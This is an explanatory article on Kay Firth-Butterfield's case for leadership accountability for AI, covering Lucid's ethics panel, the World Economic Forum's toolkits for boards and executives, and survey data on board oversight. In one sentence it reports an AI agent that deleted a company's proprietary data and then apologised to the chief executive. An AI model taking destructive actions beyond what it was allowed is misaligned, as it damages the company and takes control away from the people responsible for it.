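# Kay Firth-Butterfield on corporate AI ethics boards and oversight by company directors

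## Her argument and the ethics panel she led at Lucid

Kay Firth-Butterfield is a British barrister who advises companies and governments on AI governance, the rules, habits and responsibilities that determine how an organisation builds and uses AI. She worked in England as a human rights lawyer and part-time judge before moving to the United States in 2008. In 2014 she became chief AI ethics officer at Lucid, an AI start-up in Austin, Texas. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, calls her the "first-known" holder of such a post. She led AI work at the World Economic Forum from 2017 to 2023 and now runs a consultancy, Good Tech Advisory. Through most of that career she has argued that company leaders must answer for the AI their companies build or buy, and that they should seek ethical advice about it and act on that advice.

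### Directors, executives and ethics boards

Her argument concerns three groups with very unequal power. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the company's strategy and largest commitments. The board also oversees management by reviewing and questioning managers' decisions and results, without doing their work for them. It answers to the shareholders and, on some views, also to employees, customers and others the company affects.

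Executives, often called the C-suite, are the senior managers who run the company. They decide what to build, buy and sell, and they report to the board of directors. The chief executive usually picks the other executives. In some companies one person is both chief executive and chairman (the director who leads the board), so the head of management also heads the body that oversees management, which matters in Lucid's case.

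Company law does not generally require an AI ethics board or fix its powers, so whoever creates one chooses its members, remit and reporting line. The board may be internal or include outsiders. It usually advises, though a company can also let it decide certain questions, such as whether a product is fit to release. The people who created it can normally rewrite its terms or close it, which can limit its ability to restrain the company.

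### The argument

Firth-Butterfield has made much of her case piecemeal, in interviews and talks. She starts with the harm AI can do. In Poughia's *Conversations with Trailblazing Women* (2025), her example is software that helps companies find and hire talent. The software learns from historical data, so if the data reflect old prejudices, its choices will too. Bias also comes from the people who write the code, many of them men under 30, whose values, she says, may not be hers. Some American companies that bought such tools now face discrimination suits.

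More recently she has worried about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in January 2026, she said that many companies let individual departments create agents, which can quickly do great damage if nobody constrains them. On a podcast from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, she described an agent that deleted a company's proprietary data and then emailed the chief executive an apology.

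For Firth-Butterfield, trust gives a company a reason to care beyond its own lost files. In *On Responsible AI* (2021), an interview with the website ODBMS Industry Watch, she said that customers are worried about AI and that companies need to understand this and act on it. By 2025, she was warning on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI that hasty deployment without safeguards was eroding public confidence. She finds the same problem among staff. Chief executives tell her they cannot understand why employees don't use the AI provided, and she replies that the employees trust neither the AI nor their bosses' intentions about their jobs.

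This appeal to self-interest has a gap. Distrust restrains a company only when the distrustful person can take something away from it. A job applicant rejected by a biased program is probably not a customer of the employer, let alone of the firm that wrote the program, and may never learn that software was involved. Firth-Butterfield addresses part of this problem by pointing to the courts. She told The Innovator that people are increasingly bringing cases over AI-related negligence, even where there is little regulation. But courts are slow. She pointed out in CXOTalk's *AI*, an online broadcast of November 2016, that in a common law system without legislation, judges can't rule on something until it has happened. In the meantime companies must govern themselves, though she does not offer self-governance as a replacement for law. When her 2021 interviewer asked whether governments should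 use soft or hard mechanisms, she answered "both".

She next considers who inside the company should govern AI. In *On Responsible AI* she complained that chief executives were not imagining their company's future with AI and often left the subject to a chief technology officer, while boards of directors often had no technologists who could help the chief executive think it through. A technology officer can measure how often a hiring tool turns down qualified women, but technical skill does not settle whether the company should use a tool with that error rate. That decision depends on whom the company is prepared to harm and for what benefit, so it belongs with people who answer for the whole company. But those people may not understand what they are answering for. Firth-Butterfield told MIT Sloan Management Review in 2020 that many companies were under instructions to "go out and get AI"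 without knowing what they were getting, and that a board of directors able to ask the right question was "absolutely crucial". The Forum's toolkit for boards of directors, published that January, was intended to give directors questions to ask.

Firth-Butterfield said in 2021 that companies should "set up ethics advisory boards and then follow the advice". She would also accept internal teams instead of an ethics board, provided companies follow their advice.

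Following an ethics board's advice is harder than setting up the board, which takes some fees and meetings. Following unwelcome advice may mean giving up a product launch or a large customer. A company that sets up a board but doesn't follow its advice can be accused of ethics washing, which means advertising a commitment to ethics that doesn't change what the company does.

The phrase is also ambiguous. Read strictly, it means directors and executives must always do what the ethics board recommends. The ethics board would then be running that part of the company, and it is hard to see how the leaders would remain responsible for the result. That fits poorly with everything else she says about leaders. A looser reading fits better, in which leaders should follow the advice unless they have reasons against it that they are willing to state and defend, and the decision stays theirs. She did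 not say in the interview which she meant, and the two readings would lead to quite different institutions.

She would take some questions away from companies altogether. In 2025 she told the IAPP that the public and elected governments should decide whether to build superintelligent AI, because the choice was too important to leave to commerce. That would rule out leaving the decision to a company's ethics board, even if the company always followed the board's advice.

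### The panel at Lucid

By 2021 she had already tried to build such a body at Lucid. In 2014, on a ten-hour flight from Heathrow to Austin, she happened to meet Michael Stewart, who ran the company and was thinking about AI ethics. As they got off the plane, he asked her to be his chief AI ethics officer.

Lucid's product was Cyc, a reasoning system that the computer scientist Doug Lenat had begun in 1984. It holds a vast store of knowledge too obvious for an encyclopedia. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example that a dropped apple falls to the ground. Cyc draws conclusions from such facts and can show the reasoning behind an answer. Lucid was selling it mainly to finance and healthcare firms. According to Xconomy's *Austin's Lucid Aims to Make Artificial Intelligence More Human*, doctors at the Cleveland Clinic used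 it to search 5 million patient records for people suited to clinical trials, by Lucid's own account 10,000 times faster than with older methods. An ethics adviser can use the displayed reasoning to check why the system chose particular patients.

In January 2016, Firth-Butterfield described Lucid's Ethics Advisory Panel in a lecture at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Lucid AI's Ethics Advisory Panel* (2016). Elektor's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World* (2016) reported that the panel's role was to advise the company, contribute to public debate about AI, and serve as a resource for people outside Lucid. She planned for about 12 members and had 5 active ones.

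Each feature of the design can be read as a defence against a particular pressure. Elektor gives a purpose for only two of them, the budget and the reporting line, which it says were meant to ensure independence.

The planned members were AI researchers, ethicists, lawyers, policymakers and people who would represent groups that AI affects, such as children. Any software company hears from its engineers and paying customers, but children are neither, so someone has to represent their interests.

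The panel had its own budget. An adviser who must ask the managers she criticises for money can expect to lose it in the next round of cuts. Firth-Butterfield, the panel's chief officer, reported to the chairman rather than the chief executive. A chief executive has a strong reason to shelve advice that gets in the way of sales, and the chairman leads the board, which can overrule the chief executive.

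Lucid also created the panel before its go-to-market strategy, the plan for whom to sell to and how. Once a company has promised a product to a customer, acting on an ethical objection costs money. Firth-Butterfield told CXOTalk that her work at Lucid was about responsible design from the first idea of a product through to its sale and use. However, the panel was early only in relation to the commercial push. Lucid dated from 2008, so the business was already six years old, and Xconomy mentions earlier government customers, including the US Forest Service.

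Starting early also has a limit, which David Bray, then chief information officer of the US Federal Communications Commission, raised with her on the same broadcast. He said the terrorists who attacked Mumbai planned with web searches and satellite navigation, and that he knew of no engineer who could have designed those tools to prevent that. She agreed that bad actors would always misuse technology and that the best anyone could do was try to stay ahead of them. If Bray is right, a panel that reviews only designs will miss much of the harm, and it also needs a say over what customers do with the product.

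In *The importance of human innovation in A.I. ethics*, a Mashable article from October 2015, Havens reported that someone from Firth-Butterfield's office at Lucid sat on every core product development team. He also quoted her plan to advise the leadership on "the end use of customer applications". A seat on a product team lets an adviser learn about the product early, but it also makes her a colleague of the people whose work she reviews, which is presumably why the separate budget and reporting line mattered.

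The reporting line had a serious flaw, at least at first. Havens gives Stewart's title as "founder, chairman & CEO", as does London Futurists, a discussion group, in its announcement of a talk he and Firth-Butterfield gave in August 2015. As long as he held both posts, reporting to the chairman instead of the chief executive meant reporting to the same man, who had also hired her. In May 2016, Elektor called him only co-founder and chief executive, so Lucid may have split the roles by then. It is unclear who was chairman when she gave the Cambridge lecture, but if it was still Stewart, the panel's independence depended on his goodwill.

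His goodwill may well have been real. He told Xconomy that a company that wants to be ethical in ten years should be "ethically focused and obsessed early", and he let Firth-Butterfield talk about the panel in public, which she said no AI company had done before. Google had announced an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in January 2014, but a Google spokesperson confirmed to Havens that it had made nothing about the board's work public by October 2015. Publicity gives a panel some protection, because outsiders will notice if it goes quiet, but Lucid could have withdrawn its permission for Firth-Butterfield to speak.

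The panel's known members are Firth-Butterfield and, according to Xconomy, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. There seems to be no public list of the others, and no evidence that the panel ever reached 12 members or that anyone took the seat meant for children.

There is even less evidence that the panel changed a decision. The closest is a remark to Havens, who quotes her citing Lucid's signing of an open letter on lethal autonomous weapons as an example of the key decisions on which the panel would advise the leadership. This suggests the panel had a say, but it does not show that Lucid would otherwise have refused to sign, and a company whose target customers were hospitals and banks probably had little to lose by signing. Stronger evidence would be a contract that Lucid turned down or a product it changed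 on the panel's advice, but no such case appears in the public accounts.

Her title also did not guarantee that she would be heard. In a 2024 magazine profile by Kaleh, Firth-Butterfield recalls repeatedly having to justify her work to business leaders and directors, and being left out of meetings. Kaleh does not name the company, but the passage comes directly after the account of Firth-Butterfield's appointment at Lucid.

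She had started at Lucid in October 2014. Fifteen months later, the Cambridge record of her lecture still described her as "in the process of creating" the panel. When CXOTalk interviewed her on 18 November 2016, she had left Lucid within the past month to run AI-Austin, a local collaboration between universities, industry and government. Searches turn up no successor to her, no published advice from the panel and no announcement that Lucid had closed it, so what happened to it after she left is unknown.

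## The 2020 toolkit for boards of directors

Lucid's panel served a single company, but at the World Economic Forum Firth-Butterfield turned to company directors in general, most of whom would oversee buying AI rather than building it. In September 2018 she and Ana Isabel Rollán Galindo, a fellow at the Forum from the Spanish bank BBVA, announced that they were preparing a toolkit for boards of directors. Firth Butterfield and Rollan Galindo (2018), in *AI Toolkit for Boards of Directors*, argued that directors often knew little about AI, and that their companies could lose both by missing profitable uses and by neglecting risks. They had also found directors willing to learn.

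In August 2019, Firth-Butterfield told Fortune that directors were having to make decisions about AI that they didn't really understand, and "without any tools to do so". Vanian (2019) reported in *World Economic Forum Wants to Help Companies Avoid the Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* that the Forum's guidelines would also stress the importance of ethics councils to monitor a company's AI. Many boards still lacked this knowledge after the toolkit was released. In a 2025 Deloitte survey cited by EqualAI (2026), 66% of respondents said their boards of directors had little or no knowledge or experience of AI.

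### Authors and contents

The Forum released the toolkit on 17 January 2020. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020), it had spent a year working with more than 100 companies and technology experts. The toolkit's introduction, *Empowering AI Leadership*, credits fellows from Accenture, BBVA, IBM, Saudi Aramco and the drinks maker Suntory. The other co-authors were the Australian Institute of Company Directors, the consultancy Best Practice AI, the law firm Latham & Watkins and the software company Splunk. Rollán led the project, and Firth-Butterfield headed the Forum team behind it.

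Accenture, IBM and Splunk sell AI, or services and software that go with it. They know how such systems fail, which is knowledge a guide for directors needs, but they also benefit when directors feel ready to approve a purchase. In the launch announcement, Splunk's Leonard Stein recommended the toolkit partly as a way for directors to find new sources of business value, and VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches toolkit to help corporate boards build AI-first companies* (2020) also emphasized the commercial side in its headline. BBVA and Suntory, by contrast, are mainly buyers of AI, and the project lead came from BBVA. The toolkit does not identify which firm wrote which passage, so readers can only guess at the sellers' influence from the balance of the contents.

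Eight of the toolkit's 13 modules deal with strategy. They cover brand, competition, customers, cybersecurity, the operating model, people and culture, technology, and sustainable development. Four "control" modules cover audit, ethics, governance and risk, and one module covers the duties that directors have in every area. A glossary explains the technical terms. (The launch announcement counted only 12 modules, probably because sustainable development was a late addition.) Most modules contain a description of the topic, the directors' responsibilities, tools for oversight, a suggested meeting agenda and further reading. Directors can pick the modules that match their committees, but the Forum strongly recommends the ethics module to all of them.

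In 2018 Firth-Butterfield and Rollán imagined an interactive tool that would adapt to a director's industry, region and committee. The finished toolkit is a simpler set of web pages and matching PDFs.

### The argument from corporate governance

Executives choose and run a company's AI, so the claim that directors must concern themselves with it needs an argument. The World Economic Forum's argument, which is spread across several modules of the toolkit, draws on the 2015 edition of the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance. The Forum describes these principles as guidelines for boards of directors, adopted by the Council of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and endorsed by the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies.

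1. Under Principle VI.A, directors should act "on a fully informed basis", and under VI.D.1 their work includes reviewing strategy, major plans and policies on risk.
2. Under VI.C, they have a key role in setting the company's ethical tone, by their own conduct and through the executives they appoint and oversee.
3. Directors cannot judge whether an AI plan meets the company's ethical standards if nobody has written any.
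4. So directors must see to it that someone writes standards for AI.
5. Standards do little good if violations stay hidden, and under IV.E employees and others should be free to report unethical practices to the directors. So directors must also give whistleblowers direct and confidential access to an independent director, one without a job in management or other close ties to the company.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is convincing. Suppose executives report that a hiring program picks men slightly more often than equally qualified women. A director with no written standard has nothing to judge the difference against and will probably accept it.

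But the argument only requires directors to ensure that standards exist, so a code that merely promises to "consider fairness" would satisfy the fourth step. The Forum was aware of this danger, and in the ethics module it complains that technology companies' public codes are often aspirational and sometimes lack specific commitments. The argument also doesn't show that a company needs an ethics board, which is only one way to produce the standards. The company's lawyers or executives could write them instead.

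Under Principle VI.A, directors should act in the best interest of the company and its shareholders, and VI.C recommends high ethical standards because they serve the company's long-term interests. Like Firth-Butterfield's appeal to customers' trust, this reasoning gives a director who thinks only of the company's interests little reason to protect people who cannot hurt it.

The Principles are guidelines, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. Directors must follow the company law of their own country, and the Forum tells them to ask their lawyers how the Principles apply. *Board Oversight of AI Risk Through an Ethical Lens*, an article on the website of the law firm Sidley Austin, recommends voluntary ethical frameworks to directors as "soft law" because clear legal rules on AI are missing. The OECD revised the Principles in 2023, so the toolkit's numbering refers to an older text.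 The revision affects the argument only if it releases directors from informing themselves or from caring about the company's ethics, which is unlikely in a governance code.

### The five ethics tools

The ethics module turns the fourth step into a procedure with five tools, arranged roughly in the order a company would need them.

Directors and the ethics board can begin a code of ethics with the first tool, which sets out eight broad principles, more specific ones under each, and a way to judge how relevant each is to the company. Another tool, for use before an ethics board exists, contains suggested goals and guidance for it and lists matters the directors should settle in advance. A third helps directors choose the ethics board's members. It sets out four main requirements, each with questions to ask and actions to take during the search.

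Directors use the last two tools once the ethics board has drafted a code. They use one to assess the draft, and the other to check whether they are getting the information they need and whether anyone is monitoring and enforcing the code.

The ethics board writes the draft, and the directors judge it. The Forum also wants the ethics board to be independent, and it tells directors to discuss how they can support the drafting without compromising that independence. This is difficult because the same directors set the ethics board's goals, pick its members and decide its resources. The Forum lets each company decide whether to adopt safeguards such as the Lucid panel's separate budget and reporting line.

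### The governance tool

The ethics board's power depends on a form that directors complete in four steps. The form is in another module, the World Economic Forum's *Governance*.

They first go through a long list of activities that may need governing, from providing ethics training to choosing an algorithm, and they delete what doesn't apply and add what is missing. They then record, for each activity, whether anyone governs it now and whether the responsibility should stay put, move to another committee or executive, or go to a new committee. The third step is to decide whether to have an AI ethics board and which committee of directors should oversee AI. In the fourth, they assign responsibility for each activity, using a key with seven entries:

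- **Oversight:** reviews decisions that others have already approved
- **Approve:** approves decisions
- **Decide:** makes decisions
- **Recommend:** recommends a course of action
- **Counsel:** gives non-binding advice
- **Execute:** carries out decisions
- **Informed:** learns of decisions and of how others carry them out

"Oversight" in the key is narrower than in ordinary use because it begins only after someone has approved the decision. An ethics board with oversight of a purchase might therefore review it after the contract is signed. The Forum doesn't explain how "recommend" differs from "counsel". Perhaps a recommendation is a formal stage that the decision-maker has to wait for, while counsel is advice that anyone may offer. Neither entry clearly binds anybody.

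An invented example shows how the form works. A retailer with 300 shops wants to buy software that ranks job applicants. It has a new AI ethics board with outside members, and its directors have made their technology committee responsible for AI. The activities below are adapted from the Forum's list. The form has columns for the ethics board and the board of directors. The example adds a column for executives because directors must also name the executives responsible.

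| Activity | Ethics board | Directors' technology committee | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the vendor | Counsel | Approve | Head of personnel: decide |
| Setting policy on bias by gender or ethnicity | Counsel | Decide | Head of personnel: recommend, execute |
| Trading accuracy against fairness | Counsel | Informed | Head of technology: decide |
| Choosing whether recruiters can overrule the software | Counsel | Informed | Head of personnel: decide |
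| Monitoring and reporting violations | Counsel | Oversight | Head of legal: execute |

Suppose the retailer tests the software on old applications and finds that it rejects qualified women twice as often as equally qualified men. The ethics board advises against buying it. The head of personnel needs thousands of temporary staff before Christmas and decides to buy it anyway. The committee approves the purchase because the policy on bias only requires managers to take "reasonable steps". Everyone has done what the form assigned to them, and the retailer can truthfully announce that an independent ethics board reviewed the purchase.

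If the ethics board's entry for selecting the vendor had been "approve", the purchase could not have gone ahead without its consent. The form permits this, and some of the Forum's questions imply a board with that kind of authority. For instance, directors must consider whether an existing ethics board is independent enough to make decisions "unimpeded by commercial interests", and who should enforce the code of ethics if the ethics board doesn't. Other questions could lead directors to create a weaker body, such as whether a separate AI ethics committee would improve the company's reputation, since a committee with no power might do that well. A company can answer every question conscientiously and still enter "counsel" as the ethics board's role in every decision.

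In the Forum's defence, it was writing for companies of every kind in every country, and could hardly fix an ethics board's powers for all of them. The form also helps directors see where an ethics board is weak. Many companies have no written record of who can stop an AI purchase, but a director who reads the retailer's completed form will notice at once that the ethics board can't. However, the tool doesn't require the company to show the form to outsiders.

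Other guidance for directors takes firmer positions on whether an ethics board should have a veto. *AI in the Boardroom* (2023), from Britain's Institute of Directors, calls for a cross-functional ethics committee with "the power to veto". *How boards can gain from uncertainty*, from the Swiss business school IMD, says that no business can give a veto to an advisory board made up largely of outsiders. These positions are compatible if "cross-functional" means staff from several departments, as it usually does. But IMD's claim is too strong. As Schuett points out in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, and its members are outsiders. Still, letting outsiders make final decisions about posts gives them much less power than letting them block a product.

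A duty to give reasons for rejecting the ethics board's advice best fits Firth-Butterfield's own position. It would give the ethics board more power than a purely advisory role, but less than a veto. The Forum's key has no entry for this duty. A company could add one, or add a row to the form for answering the ethics board in writing, but the Forum doesn't suggest either.

The example also shows that the form omits recourse for job applicants. It has rows on recourse for customers and employees, including ways to request a review of an AI decision that affected them, but its section on the public covers only lobbying and good works. The Forum did consider applicants, since it lists unfair limits on people's opportunities to work among the risks that need a policy. A careful retailer would add a row for applicants in the first step, but others could finish the form without noticing that the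 people their software rejects have nowhere to complain.

The form has rows for tracking AI systems that the central technology department doesn't run, and for setting rules for groups that want to run their own. These rows are still relevant. Six years later, Firth-Butterfield was warning about departments that create their own AI agents, which is much the same problem. The toolkit's general account of AI is more dated. In the introduction, the World Economic Forum told directors that general AI, which it described as robots that think and act like people, was "many years away", and that systems for specific purposes would multiply in the meantime. General-purpose models have since taken over many jobs that once needed separate systems, which makes the form harder to use. A director can review the purchase of a hiring program, but staff may start ranking applicants with an assistant they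 already use for everything else, without anyone having bought it for that.

### Reception and use

Early reviews were friendly and mostly descriptive. Latham & Watkins (2020) called the toolkit "first-of-its-kind", but the firm had helped to write it, as had the executives from IBM, BBVA, Splunk and Saudi Aramco who praised it in the launch announcement. Morrison (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for an American association of governance professionals, summarised the modules and described them as a "how-to" guide to directors' responsibilities. The headline of Malin (2020), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, was *New AI toolkit from the World Economic Forum is promising because it's free*. Firth-Butterfield herself promoted the toolkit to Australian directors in *Directors, are you up to speed on the ethics of AI*. The World Economic Forum followed the toolkit with a companion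 for executives, *Empowering AI Leadership* (2022).

Research on similar toolkits offers more searching criticism. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates. Most were for technical staff. The researchers found that the toolkits often called for wide participation but gave little guidance on how to achieve it or handle differences in power inside an organisation. An engineer might learn from such a toolkit how to measure bias, but not what to do when her manager wants to ship the product despite the bias.

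The Forum's toolkit was not in the sample, and part of the criticism does not apply to it. Its readers are the people with power, and they must state on the governance form how much power each party holds. But Wong and colleagues also noticed that toolkits present ethics to executives and directors as a business risk and a way to stand out from competitors. This is true of the Forum's governance module, which opens with trillions of dollars in expected value and the danger to a company's reputation. The module also gives the members of an ethics board no more help than the engineer gets. They can learn from the form that their advice is non-binding, but not how to persuade the directors who appointed them.

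It is unknown whether the toolkit changed what any board of directors did. Firth-Butterfield said in *On Responsible AI* that people had downloaded it more than 50,000 times by 2021, and that many boards had found it useful. The figure shows wide interest, but not how many of those people were directors, read the modules or completed the governance form. The favourable reports come from the toolkit's own sponsor and include no names or examples.

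In 2018 the World Economic Forum asked for companies to pilot the toolkit from January to June 2019, and it later wrote that directors at participating companies had tested its analysis of their responsibilities. Also in 2018, it was running a ten-minute survey on how directors oversaw AI and what they needed to learn. The Forum could easily have asked the pilot directors the same questions before and after they used the toolkit, to get at least a rough idea of whether the toolkit helped. No such comparison seems to have appeared, nor any account of what the pilot companies did differently afterwards.

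## The 2022 toolkit for executives and her advice to companies since

A board using the 2020 toolkit still depends on executives to answer its questions and carry out its decisions. When that toolkit came out, Firth-Butterfield said the Forum had found in its research that many executives and investors did not understand everything AI could do for them, or what limits they could set to keep its use ethical. VentureBeat reported the same month that she also saw a need for a toolkit for executives, based on research into non-technical companies. The Forum published one on 12 January 2022.

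Much of a director's job is asking good questions, but executives also have to answer them. At the retailer that wants software to rank job applicants, the directors can ask whether a policy on bias exists and whether anyone checks that managers follow it. The executives have to decide whether to use AI to rank applicants at all, which product to buy, who will run it and how much error to tolerate.

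### The questions in the C-suite toolkit

The Forum nevertheless built the second toolkit from questions too. Arunima Sarkar of the Forum and Theos Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, describe the order of the questions in *Artificial intelligence: What the C-suite needs to know*. The first questions are about what AI can do for the business. AI suits tasks that staff repeat often and that depend on a prediction, such as which borrowers will default. A company that automates such a task swaps staff costs, which grow with the number of cases, for the fixed cost of software.

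The next questions are about strategy, followed by people and organisation. They cover how far the company has got with AI, what is holding it back, and how to retrain staff and bring AI into every department. Responsible AI comes last in the sequence, though the Forum particularly emphasises it. Separate questions cover sustainability and industrial AI.

An executive who followed this sequence literally would choose a project before asking what harm it could do, which is the problem Lucid tried to avoid by creating its panel early. The Forum probably didn't intend this. INSEAD recommends applying ethical standards at every stage, from collecting data to deploying a model, in *AI: A World of New Opportunity and Risk*, an article on the toolkit.

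Sarkar and Evgeniou give three questions on risk and governance. They don't tie them to particular decisions, but each implies one, as the retailer's case shows:

- **What new risks does AI create for the business?** The software may treat similar applicants differently. The executives have to decide whether to go ahead, and what test result would make them drop the purchase.
- **How can the company manage these risks?** They have to decide who will keep testing the software once recruiters are using it, how often, and from whose budget.
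- **What is the role of AI governance?** They have to decide who answers for mistakes. INSEAD asks who is responsible in a lawsuit over unfair hiring informed by an algorithm. At the retailer it could be the head of personnel, who chose the software, the head of technology, who decided how much accuracy to trade for fairness, or the vendor.

INSEAD leaves its question about the lawsuit open. Sarkar and Evgeniou argue that asking the right questions about such a complex subject can matter at least as much as answering them. That is a good defence of a guide for directors, but a weaker one of a guide for executives. The retailer's managers could ask the right question, each conclude that somebody else is responsible, and leave the applicants no better off.

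INSEAD is firmer about choosing projects, and advises executives to start with simple models that people can explain and avoid complex ones that add a little accuracy but are much harder to interpret. This is mainly business advice, but it would also help the retailer find out why the software had turned somebody down. INSEAD's example of good practice is an unnamed North American bank whose technical staff corrected the data behind a credit-scoring algorithm so that it would not shut out eligible applicants from minority groups. INSEAD gives much of the credit to the executives who invested in the work, which is plausible, but it provides no figures on how the bank's lending changed.

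Like the board toolkit, the World Economic Forum's *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022) is a collective work. It credits a collaboration of AI experts and executives without listing authors. Evgeniou contributed, and supporting research came from an INSEAD institute and Best Practice AI, which also co-wrote the board toolkit. Simon Greenman of Best Practice AI said at the launch that AI, like the internet, "feels optional until it's too late". Executives from Deloitte and PwC also praised the toolkit. All three firms advise companies on AI, so they benefit when executives feel they must act on it soon.

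In a one-sentence remark at the launch, Firth-Butterfield said the key skill for executives was to understand "the art of the possible" with AI while identifying the main risks. The bolder claim that ethical AI helps to distinguish market leaders comes from the toolkit's text.

### Her advice since 2023

Since leaving the Forum, Firth-Butterfield has advised large companies and written a book for general readers, *Coexisting with AI*, which Wiley published in January 2026. Its seven parts follow Shakespeare's seven ages of man, and one part is about business. She told The Innovator that this part covers what responsible AI looks like in a company and the legal consequences of neglecting it.

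She now prefers the word "wise" to "ethical". In CEO Monthly's *Coexisting With AI*, an interview from early 2026, she said that most people don't want a lecture on acting ethically, but that companies are very willing to adopt guardrails when she points out that these will save them the cost of problems. This approach probably makes her advice easier to sell, but it has the same gap as her argument from trust, because some guardrails protect only people who cannot make the company pay.

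Firth-Butterfield wants companies to train all employees and thinks letting them train themselves is a bad idea, because "they don't know what they don't know". She told the IAPP that training also reduces fear and that staff who understand AI can suggest uses for it. In a July 2025 interview with Assured Intelligence, she said teams should use generative AI only after the legal department has approved it and executives understand how the company uses it.

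She also tells companies to check anything AI helped prepare before it goes out. Her example in The Innovator is a global company that used AI to write a report full of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The report brought bad press and is now part of the company's data, where it can mislead anyone who uses it. She said generative AI hallucinates "up to 60% of the time", but rates vary greatly between models and tasks, so a company needs to measure the error rate of the tools its own staff use.

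Her best example of leaders being held responsible for AI comes from the courts. According to Firth-Butterfield, UK lawyers who file documents containing hallucinations risk a fine, the loss of their licence or prison, and so does the head of their chambers or law firm. This gives a head of chambers a personal reason to make sure junior colleagues check their work. Lawyers also need to check the other side's filings. Her colleagues often find hallucinations in them, and one found a deepfaked medical report in a personal injury case.

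She told Assured Intelligence that companies buying AI should "hold your suppliers' feet to the fire". A buyer cannot assume that responsibility stays with the seller, since the American companies being sued over hiring tools had bought those tools. She takes the same view of AI's environmental impact. Some European companies with environmental commitments say that the model's provider is responsible for this impact, an argument she told The Innovator she doesn't find valid.

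She wants companies to have guidelines on why they create AI agents, how they use them and how they constrain them. The board toolkit's rows for tracking departments' own AI systems address the same worry. In 2020, though, a department usually needed specialists and a budget to build such a system, and many of these systems only made predictions for a person to act on. Now an employee without technical training can set up an agent in an afternoon, and the agent can act by itself.

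A list of systems is therefore less useful than it was. If the retailer's personnel department builds an agent that reads applications and sends out rejections, the agent may have rejected hundreds of people before anyone adds it to the list. A limit on what agents may do, such as requiring a person to approve each rejection, applies from the agent's first day. The form has room for such a rule, but directors would have to know to ask for it.

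Ethics boards do not come up in any of these four interviews. Firth-Butterfield hasn't withdrawn her earlier call for them, and she told the IAPP that companies can build principles for AI from their mission statements. But her emphasis has moved from a body that advises the leadership to habits the whole company should learn.

### What she would not leave to companies

Firth-Butterfield recommends training and checking, which are forms of self-governance, partly because she thinks there is little AI law. She told The Innovator that there was no AI regulation "to speak of", especially in the United States. A few months earlier she had told the IAPP that about a third of US states had some kind of AI legislation. The two remarks are consistent if she means that the state laws are too narrow or too scattered to guide a company that operates nationally.

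Her support for both soft and hard law goes back to her time at the Forum. In *On Responsible AI* she said that AI needs every type of governance, from norms to regulation, depending on the risk. She places technical standards between the two, and has worked on them with the IEEE, an engineering association, since 2015. She was more doubtful about certificates for trustworthy AI, because nobody had the authority to decide who could issue them. She expected that, without a role for governments, certificates would multiply until no one could tell the good from the bad.

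Firth-Butterfield told the IAPP that she objects to companies such as OpenAI and Google working towards superintelligence when society has never said it wants it. The trust argument she uses with other companies has little force here, because people can't opt out of the effects of a superintelligent system the way customers who distrust a bank's AI can change banks. She does not explain how the public would decide, or what should happen if voters in different countries disagree.

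CEO Monthly reported that she was due to give evidence to a UK parliamentary select committee on AI and law. It is unclear whether she did.

### How many directors oversee AI

EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, published in January 2026, reports that 62% of directors set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI, up from 28% in 2023. The 62% comes from the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body. It represents 91 of the 146 people who answered the question, and a single discussion would be enough for someone to answer yes.

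The increase is harder to check, because EqualAI doesn't give the wording of the 2023 question. The wording changed in NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), where 62% of respondents set aside time for AI in 2025, while 23% had said in 2023 that AI featured regularly in discussions. A board that discussed AI at only one meeting would fit the first description but not the second, so some of the rise may come from the change in wording.

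The more demanding steps were much less common in NACD's public-company survey. Some 36% of respondents said their boards of directors had adopted a framework for governing AI, and 27% said their boards had written AI into a committee's charter. Only 23% reported commissioning or carrying out an audit of where the company was using AI, which is how directors might learn about agents that departments have built for themselves. Just 6%, or nine people, said their boards had set measures for management's reports on AI, without which directors see what management chooses to show them.

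More recent data suggest progress, but also a shortage of expertise. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies. Among those who would replace a colleague, the share citing insufficient expertise rose from 21% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Yet 81% of directors rated a fit with the board's culture as very important in their next recruit, while only 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming a director with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, though those directors still made up only 5% of the total.

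Large companies are much more likely to disclose that their directors oversee AI. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), 54% of the S&P 100, which are among the largest American companies, disclosed such oversight in 2025. ISS-Corporate, a governance consultancy, put the share at 22% for the S&P 500 and 6% for the Russell 3000, which includes many small companies. EqualAI gives 31.6% for the S&P 500, so researchers evidently differ on what counts as oversight.

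Such oversight is more common among Europe's largest companies, where *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) found it at around seven in ten. More than half of the large companies in continental Europe had an AI policy, up from about one in five a year earlier. In the United States, 21% of the Russell 1000 had one.

In *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a survey for IBM of 3,221 executives at large organisations in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board of directors or senior leadership in the past year, and 40% of those organisations had changed their AI governance in response. The other 60% may already have had policies that dealt with the problem. IBM sells AI governance software, so it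 stands to gain if governance appears to lag behind incidents.

### What US law requires of directors

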